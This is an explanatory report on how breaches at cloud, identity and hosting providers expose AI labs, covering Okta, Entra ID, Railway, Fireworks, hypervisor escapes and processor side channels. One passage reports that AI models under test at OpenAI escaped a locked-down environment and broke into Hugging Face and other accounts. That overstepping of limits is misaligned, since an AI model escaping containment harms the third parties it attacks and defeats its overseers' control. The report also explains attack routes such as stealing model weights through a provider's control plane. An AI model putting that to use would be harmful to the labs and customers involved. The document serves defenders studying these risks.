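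Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days because they searched for access to support cases and the log entries linked to them. According to Bradbury's later account, the intruder went straight to the support system's Files tab, which recorded a different type of event, with a different ID, than opening a file from within a case. This probably explains why the logs, as Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT) noted, showed nobody opening 1Password's HAR file until after the attack on 1Password, which seemed to clear the support system.

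BeyondTrust had already found signs of this problem. It asked Okta's support staff on October 3 to involve the security team, and explained on calls on October 11 and 13 why it believed someone had broken into Okta. It also asked for Okta's logs and compared them with its own activity. BeyondTrust's chief technology officer, Marc Maiffret, told TechTarget that some of the company's requests to the support portal were "nonexistent in the logs they gave us."

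Okta found the service account only after BeyondTrust, one of its customers, supplied an internet address. A few months earlier, Microsoft had also needed evidence from a customer, the State Department, to find an intruder in its own systems. BeyondTrust is a security company, and its staff could trace the attack to Okta and keep raising it with Okta. A small AI start-up without such staff might have accepted the suggestion that one of its own laptops was infected.

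Customers were still at risk after Okta disabled the service account. Cloudflare detected an attack on its systems the next day, and Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) concluded in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder still had access to Okta's support system on October 18. Okta says that access ended on October 17. Most likely, the intruder had downloaded Cloudflare's token before losing access. Okta's logs were missing the last hours of the intrusion, so it didn't find the remaining stolen files or cancel the tokens in them until October 19.

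### How customers limited the damage

BeyondTrust's account of the attack on it is the most detailed. On October 2, one of its Okta administrators uploaded a HAR file at an Okta support agent's request. Within 30 minutes, someone in Malaysia, or using a relay there, was sending the administrator's session token to Okta.

BeyondTrust had changed Okta's default settings so that administrators could open the management console only from company-managed devices running Okta's verification app (BeyondTrust, 2023). This kept the attacker out of the console. The attacker then tried the main dashboard, but Okta required a second form of identification there.

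The attacker then switched to Okta's API, which lets software send commands without using the web pages. The API accepted the stolen token and wasn't covered by the console rule, so the attacker was able to create a user named "svc_network_backup," which resembled BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, partly because the administrator appeared to be active in Malaysia without having signed in there. Staff disabled the new account before anyone used it.

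BeyondTrust sells the monitoring product it credits with the detection, so its praise for the product deserves some caution. But Okta's timeline supports BeyondTrust's dates, and BeyondTrust openly describes the gap in its defenses. The attacker created an account even though BeyondTrust had followed good practice. Customers could set strict rules for the console but had much less control over the API, and only Okta could change that.

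The administrator also used FIDO2, a sign-in method that resists phishing. FIDO2 couldn't stop someone from reusing a session that had already begun, but it helped staff quickly rule out a phishing site as the source of the stolen token.

At 1Password, Okta blocked the attacker from an IT employee's dashboard, according to The Hacker News (2023). The attacker then altered and activated a connection that let 1Password's Okta account accept sign-ins from Google, another identity provider, probably to create a way back in. The attacker also requested a list of administrators, and 1Password discovered the intrusion because the employee received an email about that report, which they hadn't requested. 1Password later blocked sign-ins through other identity providers, shortened administrators' sessions and reduced the number of people with the highest privileges.

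The attacker got further into Cloudflare's Okta account, taking over two employees' accounts and using a session with administrator rights. Zaman and colleagues say Cloudflare's security team contained the attack before it reached customer data or the production network. Cloudflare contacted Okta about the attack before Okta warned it.

Customers could also have removed the tokens from the recordings before uploading them, as Okta recommends. This would have prevented the attacks, but an administrator dealing with a fault could easily forget to do it. A provider could instead remove the tokens automatically when a file arrives.

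### What Okta disclosed and changed afterwards

When Okta announced the breach on October 20, it said that customers it hadn't contacted faced no impact to their Okta accounts or support tickets. On November 29, it disclosed that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its customer support users, as KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported. The people who contact Okta's support are often the administrators of their companies' sign-in systems, so the list would help an attacker send them convincing phishing messages, though it wouldn't give access to any accounts by itself.

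By early November, Okta had disabled the service account, added monitoring to the support system and blocked employees from using personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops. These steps address the specific route the intruder took. Okta also introduced a more general protection, a feature that makes administrators sign in again if their network location changes during a session.

This is a form of the bound tokens that the Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended. It should stop a thief in another country from reusing a session in the management console, but Okta didn't say whether it also covered the API. At release, it covered only administrators, and customers had to turn it on themselves. None of the four changes would remove tokens from the HAR files customers upload.

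### The passwords Cloudflare didn't change

Cloudflare remained exposed after Okta had closed the breach. The October intruder had obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare tried to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company missed one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed that nobody used them.

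On November 14, nearly four weeks after the first attack, someone began trying these credentials. They failed on Cloudflare's Okta account and customer dashboard but worked on its internal wiki and bug database. The intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "secret" and "token," and read tickets about replacing passwords, getting around second-factor checks and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder later installed software that gave them continuous access to the server, and viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories. Cloudflare assumed that 76 of those had been copied out of its systems.

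Cloudflare's security team received an alert on November 23, two minutes after the intruder added one of the service accounts to an administrator group. The team disabled the account 35 minutes later and removed the intruder's remaining access the next day. Cloudflare believes a government was behind the attack. It found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or its global network, and the outside security firm CrowdStrike found nothing Cloudflare had missed.

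In the cleanup, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from an unopened data center in Brazil back to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.

Cloudflare inherited the October attack from Okta because it couldn't inspect or repair Okta's support system. By the time of the November intrusion, Cloudflare knew about the theft and could have replaced every stolen credential without Okta's help, and it accepted responsibility for failing to do so. An AI lab in the same position would need an accurate list of the credentials its identity system can reach, including old ones that seem unused. It would also need to know that a theft had occurred, and Okta was slow to discover this one.

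### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Outsiders can also get into an AI lab through its business software. In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has named the suppliers or the flaws.

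Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements could be true if Cathedral's figure leaves out the failed attempts.

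Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems but said that customers' conversations with Claude, its source code and its model weights were safe. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The date Anthropic gave was the day it detected the activity. *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* (서 and 최, 2026) reports that Cathedral got in on October 8 and that Anthropic became aware of it on October 10. The exposed data included names, email addresses and spending figures for about 100 South Korean business accounts. Anthropic told South Korea's privacy regulator on October 31 and its business customers on November 7.

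The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Cathedral, which was taking part in Anthropic's program for outside researchers, says it accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose everything it had done and exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires researchers to report any data they access by accident and forbids attacks that compromise other people's accounts. Cathedral has a commercial interest in the finding looking serious, while Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and stood to benefit if it looked minor.

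Neither side's account suggests a failure at Anthropic's cloud hosts or in its staff sign-in. The problem was in the business software, but it is unclear whether Anthropic inherited it. If the flaw was in a service run by a supplier, only the supplier could have fixed it. Anthropic was partly at fault if it had given the software more access than it needed or hadn't installed an available update. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told *The Washington Post* that connecting outside applications to company systems was already a huge problem for everyone (Europa Press, *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has acknowledged that it needs to improve and says it will keep strengthening how it secures and monitors other companies' software.

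## Provider control planes and their authority over every customer

Cloud engineers call a provider's management systems its control plane, and the machines, disks and networks that do customers' work its data plane. A server that runs an AI model to answer users' questions is part of the data plane, while the system that created the server is part of the control plane.

A provider's authority through the control plane covers every customer's account. Customers can't revoke that authority and see little of how the provider uses it. A lab's engineers also use the control plane every day, but their permissions cover only the lab's own account. If a thief steals an engineer's password, the lab can cancel the password and check what the thief did.

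### From the control plane to the weights

Suppose a lab keeps a model's weights on an encrypted disk attached to a rented virtual machine. The lab has installed every update, its software has no flaws, and only three engineers can sign in. An intruder with full authority over the provider's control plane can still read the weights without signing in. The intruder takes a snapshot of the disk, as customers do for backups, and creates a new disk from it. The new disk is still encrypted, so the intruder changes the key's permissions to let another machine use it. When the intruder attaches the disk to that machine, the provider's key service decrypts the data as it would for the lab's machine, without revealing the key, and the intruder can read the weights.

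When an intruder snapshots a lab's disk through the provider's control plane, the lab's server keeps running normally and its logs show nothing unusual. The lab might notice the snapshot in the provider's record of control-plane commands, if the intruder used the ordinary commands and somebody at the lab was watching for them. Encryption doesn't help because the provider also decides who may use the key, which is why some customers keep their keys elsewhere.

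An intruder gaining authority over every customer is a worst case. Large providers split authority among many internal systems, so a credential stolen from one shouldn't work on the rest, and one customer's request shouldn't reach another customer's data. The damage an intruder can do depends on whether the systems enforce those limits.

### The actor-token flaw in Entra ID

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that part of Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organizations, did not enforce the boundary between customers. He wrote in *One Token to rule them all* (2025) that the flaw could have let him take over every Entra ID tenant in the world, except probably those in Microsoft's separate national clouds.

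The flaw involved actor tokens, which Microsoft's services use to act for a user in requests to each other. Microsoft had never documented these tokens publicly. Suppose the mail service looks up a group in the lab's directory on behalf of Ana, the engineer from the earlier example. The mail service gets an actor token that authenticates it and attaches a statement that it is acting for Ana. The directory then treats the request as hers.

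An old interface to the directory, the Azure AD Graph API, failed to check that the token came from the same tenant as the data. In an alert circulated by Abu Dhabi's financial center, ADGM (2025), the UAE's Cyber Security Council called this a failure to validate the tenant boundary.

An attacker could therefore request an actor token in their own tenant and write a statement naming a user in someone else's. The statement had to include the victim's tenant number, which anyone can look up from the organization's web domain, and the user's internal number, which an attacker could find by trying many possibilities. Mollema also found that an attacker could skip the guessing by reading guest entries. Many directories list guests from other organizations, and each entry included the guest's number in their home directory, so an attacker could move from one organization to the next. The attacker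 didn't need a stolen signing key, because Microsoft had issued the actor token.

According to SecurityWeek, the attacker could read users' personal details, group memberships, security rules and the recovery keys for encrypted Windows disks. By impersonating a Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of user, the attacker could also change any of these and enter every service that relied on Entra ID for sign-in. A lab that used Entra ID only for staff sign-in would have been open to intruders posing as its engineers, and one that also rented machines from Azure could have lost control of those machines.

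Mollema found that customers could not have protected themselves by changing their settings, because the tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the rules organizations use to restrict sign-ins by device or location. SecurityWeek quotes him as writing that the design "lacks almost every security control that you would want."

The victim's logs would not have shown an attacker requesting an actor token or reading data through the old interface. They would have shown changes, but the entries looked odd rather than alarming. Elastic's *Entra ID Actor Token User Impersonation Abuse* describes a detection rule that searches for entries pairing a user's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service. If an attacker posing as Ana had created an account, the entry might have shown her login name beside the name of the mail service. Some legitimate operations look the same, so a customer would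 have had to know about the flaw to recognize an attack.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it on July 17, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Microsoft later stopped applications from requesting actor tokens for the old interface, and it published the flaw in September as CVE-2025-55241. Three days is fast for a fix to a system of this size, and customers didn't have to install anything. But according to Practical 365, the flaw had remained despite the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft began after the 2023 key theft.

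The Microsoft Security Response Center correctly told customers that they didn't need to do anything to resolve the flaw. But any administrator account an attacker had used it to create before July 17 would have kept working after the repair, and the customer would have had to find and delete it.

### ChaosDB and the limits of "no evidence"

Four years earlier, Wiz had found a comparable flaw, which it named ChaosDB, in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service. In August 2021, its researchers were studying a feature that let customers run small programs on their data. They became administrators of the isolated environment in which the programs ran, then removed the network rules that blocked its access to Microsoft's management systems. From those systems they obtained certificates that let them fetch other customers' primary keys, each of which lets its holder read, change or delete an entire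 database.

Microsoft turned off the feature within two days of Wiz's report, but customers were still at risk because a Cosmos DB primary key works until the customer replaces it, unlike an actor token, which expires after 24 hours. Microsoft couldn't replace the keys itself, so it asked more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to do so.

Microsoft said in both cases that it had found no evidence of malicious use (eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Tenant Takeover Bug* reports this for the actor tokens). It may well be right, since it has internal records that its customers don't, and both flaws took considerable skill to find. But customers had no way to repeat the search, and the missing logs make an undetected intrusion hard to rule out. Microsoft had also failed to notice Storm-0558 in its own mail service until the State Department reported it.

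Disclosures like these are very good evidence that a flaw existed, since Mollema and Wiz worked out each attack in detail and Microsoft confirmed and repaired the faults. But they are poor evidence of how often attackers use such flaws, because a spy who finds one has every reason to keep it secret. The number of disclosures doesn't show how common flaws are either, because researchers concentrate on popular products and on companies that allow testing and pay for reports. A provider with few published flaws may have well-built systems or may have had little outside scrutiny.

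### Oracle's login servers

In March 2025, someone using the name rose87168 offered to sell about 6 million records from Oracle Cloud's login servers. The seller said the records covered more than 140,000 tenants and included encrypted passwords and key files. Oracle is one of OpenAI's main hosts, though no AI lab is known to have lost anything.

Oracle said there had been no breach of Oracle Cloud and that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost data. But the security company CloudSEK examined a sample of the data and concluded that the seller had broken into a working login server, probably through a known flaw in Oracle's own login software. The seller had also placed a text file on the server, and the Internet Archive had saved a copy. Several companies named in the sample confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the details were genuine.

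In April, Oracle told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers that were never part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud service. It said the hacker had not exposed any usable passwords because those on the servers were encrypted or hashed. The researcher Kevin Beaumont replied that Oracle had renamed its older service "Oracle Classic," which let it deny a breach of "Oracle Cloud" even though an intruder had been able to get into servers it ran for customers.

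By then the two sides agreed that someone had entered login servers that Oracle operated and taken customers' data. They still disagreed about how current and useful the data was. Nothing published shows that the intruder reached OCI, the service that OpenAI uses. But Oracle's first statement would have led a customer of the older service to believe that nothing had happened, and the customer could not examine the servers to check.

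### The autumn 2026 breaches at AI hosting platforms

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), an analysis for Wiz, reports that at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed intrusions in October 2026. More followed in early November. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that WorkOS, which sells sign-in systems to other software companies, also disclosed an intrusion.

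The attackers mainly wanted API keys, the long passwords that a customer's software uses to call an AI model and bill the customer's account. Thieves resell this access, a crime known as LLMjacking. Some buyers probably want it for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) argues that Anthropic's measures against distillation pushed attackers towards the hosting platforms. This is plausible, since a buyer Anthropic has blocked needs someone else's key, but it is an inference about the attackers' motive.

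**Railway**, which runs applications for developers and stores their passwords and API keys, has given the most detailed account. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker got from one customer's part of the system to many other customers' secrets. Early on October 20, the attacker used an unknown flaw to partly escape a build, the isolated process that turns a customer's code into a running program. On the shared server, the attacker found a credential that Railway's build servers used to sign in to internal systems.

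Railway had intended the credential only for build work, but an internal task scheduler accepted it as a trusted client and let the attacker read secrets from other customers' builds. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's source code. An alert reached Railway's on-call engineer about six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway replaced the credential that evening and believed it had contained the attack, but the attacker had the source code and could use AI agents to search it for other weaknesses. The attacker had decrypted some customers' stored secrets by the time Railway cut off their access the next morning.

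Railway estimates that at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected. This is an upper limit because its investigators couldn't identify which values the attacker had recovered, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026). Thieves used the stolen keys to run up $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026).

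Railway's customers also had trouble protecting themselves afterwards. The company's first notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), urged them to replace every stored secret immediately, but said that Railway had paused all deployments, so they couldn't release new versions of their applications. They could cancel an old key with the AI company that had issued it, and Railway asked those companies to cancel keys too. However, any application that depended on a cancelled key would then stop working.

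**Fireworks AI**, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions. In the first, which it discovered on October 6, attackers used its internal credentials to enter customers' accounts. The second began at an outside cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks as saying that on October 24 the intruder reached these machines through the host and ran an "unauthorized workload" on them. This closely resembles the route from control plane to data plane, although Fireworks hasn't named the host or said which of its systems failed.

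*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that attackers took billing records from Fireworks and, for a small number of customers, also took stored secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks found no sign that they obtained prompts or answers from its main service for running models. The theft of weights is most relevant to an AI lab, although the attackers seem to have come for API keys.

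Some customers lost more than they had stored with Fireworks. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use, and an attacker with Fireworks' valid credentials read driver's license data there without setting off Uber's alerts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that held records of its coding agents' work. The attacker found passwords in those records and used them to plant a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. Uber and Cursor could not have stopped the break-in at Fireworks, but they could have limited the damage, because they decided what Fireworks' credentials could open.

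The news also reached customers slowly. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that on November 2, nine days after the later intrusion, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data. An investigation found synthetic test data in the set and no customer data. Notion, which makes workplace software, still cut its connection to Fireworks by the next morning as a precaution. Four days after its first notice, Fireworks said that the intruders might have taken real customer data, which turned out to include users' chats with Notion's AI. Notion users affected by the October 24 intrusion were therefore exposed through a cloud host that even Fireworks' customers couldn't identify.

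Unauthorized activity occurred on Nvidia's Brev, a platform for working on rented AI machines, from October 4 to October 20. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, the intruder may have obtained SSH keys, which let their holder sign in to a remote computer. Brev itself had set up these keys on customers' machines, so a thief could have used them even if the customer had made no mistake. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse.

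Less has been published about other platforms. The table's figures for OpenCode, a coding tool, come from The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

| Platform | Did the provider's own systems fail? | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, October 6 and 24 | Yes, through internal credentials and then through its cloud host | Billing records; for a few, secrets, data and unfinished weights |
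| Railway, October 20–21 | Yes, in the build and management systems | Stored secrets in up to 100,000 workspaces |
| Nvidia Brev, October 4–20 | Apparently, but Nvidia has not explained how | Possibly SSH keys |
| OpenCode, October 16–17 | Yes, in what it calls a "legacy system" | Possibly the AI keys of 1.4% of users |
| Lightning AI, October 15 | Probably; it blames stolen credentials | No public total |
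| Zeabur, October 14 | Probably; it blames stolen credentials | No public total; Zeabur is closing because of the breach |
| Warp, October 23 | It suspects an outside supplier | Logs of AI agents and usage data |

There is no sign so far that a frontier lab lost data or weights in any of these breaches, but the thieves wanted access to the labs' models and got it with stolen keys. Read and McCarthy traced two companies' stolen keys to one of the breached platforms. The thieves tested both keys within 30 minutes of stealing them, so even a prompt warning from the platform would probably have come too late to prevent the first use. Several days later, they used one key to make about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon's Bedrock platform in 30 hours. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. Amazon's systems worked as designed, because the key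 was valid.

Frontier labs do most of their computing outside the platforms in the table, which are much smaller than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The breaches prove that attackers exploit providers' management systems on a large scale, but they don't show how often this happens at the hyperscalers.

### The Air Force's Cloud One

On November 27 Reuters reported that hackers had reached the control plane of Cloud One, a platform that runs dozens of internal US Air Force applications. Cloud One runs on infrastructure from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, according to *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform* (Deutscher, 2026). All four companies also sell computing to frontier labs, but the breach of Cloud One is not necessarily evidence that the labs' hosts are insecure.

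Reuters' sources said the attackers got in through a software vulnerability and reached the control plane of Cloud One, an Air Force platform that sits on top of the commercial clouds. Nobody has reported a failure in the commercial clouds themselves. The Air Force teams whose applications run on Cloud One therefore inherited a control-plane breach from another part of the Air Force. Much is still unknown, including when the attack started and whether the hackers stole sensitive data. If the flaw was in a commercial product, other organizations may have it too.

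The Air Force responded by blocking updates to applications already on the platform, so those teams also could not install fixes for a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. Railway's customers had faced a similar delay a month earlier.

### A Modal customer's open sandbox

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a locked-down environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran part of the attack from Modal, a cloud platform for developers. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Modal customer had left a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, open to anyone on the internet. Modal's own management systems did not fail.

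That explanation comes from Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, and Modal has an interest in blaming the customer. But Hugging Face had already described the sandbox as insecure. Jingxuan He, a Berkeley researcher who helped create a security test associated with the sandbox, also said that whoever set it up had left it publicly accessible.

The Modal customer could have prevented the incident by requiring a password. Railway customers had no equivalent setting, and could have lost secrets in October even if they had configured everything correctly. The Modal incident also involved only one customer's sandbox, and the models gained no authority over anyone else's.

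OpenAI later said that its models had entered four accounts on four public services with login credentials that someone had left in public view (Fortune, 2026). Those intrusions aren't evidence of a control-plane failure either, because the credentials were valid.

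## Hypervisors and the separation of one customer from another

When a provider's control plane puts two customers' virtual machines on one server, the hypervisor has to keep them apart. It divides the server's memory and processor time between them and handles operations that need the real hardware, such as writing to a disk. Engineers call each virtual machine a guest, and the server and its own software the host.

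Suppose a lab and a stranger rent virtual machines on the same server. Each virtual machine numbers its pages of memory from zero, so both have a page 5. The hypervisor keeps a table for each virtual machine that matches its page numbers to pages of the server's physical memory, and the virtual machine can't change that table. The lab's page 5 might be physical page 1,005, and the stranger's might be physical page 7,210. Whenever a virtual machine reads memory, the processor looks up the page in that machine's table. The stranger's table has no entry for physical page 1,005, so nothing the stranger runs should be able to read it.

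This separation can fail through an escape or a leak. In an escape, an attacker in one virtual machine uses a flaw in the hypervisor to run code on the host, and can then generally read or change every virtual machine on the server. In a leak, the attacker stays inside their own virtual machine but works out what is in someone else's memory from traces left in shared hardware.

### Escapes, and the AI models that find them

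AWS and Google Cloud both base their hypervisors on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. In July 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw that had been in KVM for 16 years. It lets a guest virtual machine corrupt the host's memory tables and take full control of the host. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

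The attack needs nested virtualization, which lets customers run virtual machines inside the one they rent. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) quotes Kim, who named Google's and Amazon's clouds as examples of systems the attack could threaten. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks at the time, though a working demonstration was already public. A second KVM flaw, Zapscape, needs the same feature and also lets a guest run code on the host, according to the security vendor GajShield.

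People have found such flaws for years, and AI models now find them too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its new model a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. One target was a virtual machine monitor, the part of a hypervisor that runs each guest. The model found a flaw that let a guest write into the host program's memory.

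The program's developers had used a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent this kind of error. But code that controls hardware sometimes has to bypass the language's protections, and the flaw was in code that did. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the host program, but Mythos Preview couldn't turn it into a working escape.

Anthropic didn't name the software because its developers hadn't fixed the flaw yet. It may have been Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtual machine monitor, though this is only an inference. AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for reporting a Firecracker flaw, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5747* describes the same kind of out-of-bounds write, which could crash the program and, in unusual configurations, let a guest run code on the host. The Firecracker flaw affected only users who had turned on an optional feature, and AWS stated that none of its services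 were affected, according to thenote.app's *CVE-2026-5747*, a repost of the AWS bulletin.

Other researchers soon got working escapes with AI's help. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026), published later in April, describes one that the security company Calif found by pairing frontier models with human experts. QEMU is a program that imitates disks, network cards and other devices for guests, and many cloud platforms use it alongside KVM. The security company Cyera had also used language models to find a flaw in VirtualBox, which people mostly run on desktop computers, but its *Escaping the Guest* reports only a crash.

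By August an AI agent could do much more. CyberInsider reported on a test by a researcher named Dinaburg, in which the agent took about an hour to build an attack on a flaw that had no public exploit. After the attack froze the host, Dinaburg updated its kernel. The agent then found another way out, through a networking library that QEMU uses. Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU and the library from the latest source code to remove the known flaws. The agent eventually escaped again by combining three previously unknown flaws with a KVM flaw that Linux's developers had fixed, but the test system hadn't yet received the fix.

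Dinaburg's host ran standard Debian Linux, while large providers modify their hypervisors and remove parts they don't need, so the result doesn't show that the agent could escape from a guest at AWS or Google. But a smaller provider might run something close to the standard software, and keeping that software up to date didn't stop the agent.

Official vulnerability lists don't yet show a general surge. Nanos and colleagues counted the flaws published each quarter in five products that AI clouds depend on, including Nvidia's driver and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. They found no clear effect from AI, but they did find a rise among members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. Those members may want to advertise how many bugs they have fixed. None of the five products is a hypervisor, and publication can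 lag well behind discovery. In April, Carlini and colleagues said developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found.

A provider can also try to prove that whole classes of flaws are absent. AWS has done this for the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of its hypervisor that controls all access to guests' memory. Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof shows nobody without authorization can read or change a guest's private data. The proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS has released the engine on machines with its Graviton5 processor and plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proof.

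A proof that a hypervisor keeps its guests separate is much stronger evidence than testing, which can only cover some cases. But the proof assumes the processor works correctly, and a flaw in the processor can expose a guest's memory even if the hypervisor's code has no bugs.

### How a processor leaks memory

This kind of leak uses a side channel, a measurable effect of handling a secret. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares a guess with a secret one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The program takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker who times enough guesses can work out the whole secret.

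Processors have a similar weakness. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays for a while in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. A program can sometimes work out what that data was by timing its own memory reads. Researchers published the first attacks of this type, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018.

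Another flaw discovered that year, L1TF, let a guest on many Intel processors read any data in its processor core's cache, including another customer's. Later Intel chips don't have the flaw, but providers kept their older chips and worked around it in software. Their hypervisors clear the cache at certain points before a guest resumes and don't let two customers use one core at the same time. These measures stopped one guest from directly reading another's data, but the hypervisor still sometimes ran on the same core as a guest.

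### The L1TF Reloaded experiment on Google Cloud

*Rain*, a 2025 paper by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham, showed that an attacker could use this gap in a commercial cloud. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, used a piece of KVM code in which a wrong guess by the processor could load memory of the attacker's choosing into the cache. The code was harmless by itself because the attacker could not see what had been loaded, but L1TF let the attacker read it. Google had tried to remove all such code from KVM in 2020 but had missed this piece.

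The researchers rented older servers through ordinary customer accounts, with permission from Google and AWS but no inside information about their systems. They rented whole servers so they couldn't expose other customers' data. Both companies confirmed that servers shared by customers use the same hardware and software. On each Google server, the researchers ran one virtual machine as the attacker and another as the victim. The victim was a web server with a private key that proves its identity to visitors.

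The attack recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, but the time varied widely because the first step, finding a starting point in the server's memory, took from half an hour to three days. Leaking the key itself took less than half an hour. The attack read about one byte per second, and about half the bytes came out wrong because of a defense that Google hasn't described publicly. The attacker could still check the result because the key consists of two very large prime numbers, and a mistake almost always produces a number that isn't prime. When the group filled the server with other heavy work, all 10 runs succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

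On AWS, the same method read some of the host's memory but not the victim's. AWS's hypervisor keeps guests' memory out of its own memory map, so a wrong prediction by the processor while running the hypervisor can't fetch it. Hertogh and colleagues confirmed this for guests' main memory but didn't check every other place where a guest's data might pass through the host, such as disk and network buffers.

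Neither company's monitoring detected these attacks over several months, even though Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. A lab renting the victim machine would have been even less likely to detect them, because the attacker never entered that machine.

Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers. It paid the group more than $150,000, the most its cloud bug-bounty program had ever paid. It also changed the hypervisor on its affected servers to normally run without access to sensitive data. Both Google and Amazon removed the faulty KVM code. Amazon replied that its customers' guest data was not at risk, and Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that "No additional action is required by AWS customers". According to CyberScoop, Amazon had paid for part of the research.

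An attacker would also need to get a virtual machine onto the same server as the target. The experiment began with the two already sharing a server. The server would also need an old processor. The Google machines used Intel's Skylake generation, from the 2010s. A lab's newest AI servers probably have later processors, but the machines that run its websites or internal tools may not.

Google and AWS handled this fairly well, because they allowed the tests and fixed the flaws the tests revealed. VUSec, the Amsterdam group, told the two companies that it thought providers with closed security policies put their users at more risk. Outsiders don't have comparable evidence about those providers.

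### VMScape on newer processors

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, affects newer hardware. It exploits the branch predictor, the part of a processor that uses past behavior to guess which way a program will go next. On the affected chips, a guest can influence the predictor's guesses for the host. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) lists all five generations of AMD's Zen processors and Intel's Coffee Lake as vulnerable to the underlying attacks. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* also lists several newer Intel generations.

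On an AMD Zen 4 processor, a malicious guest read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and found a disk encryption key. The attack took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes, according to the researchers' statement in SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. SC Media puts the time at under 13 minutes and reports that the attack read 98.7% of bytes correctly but succeeded only 43% of the time. An attacker could presumably try again after a failure.

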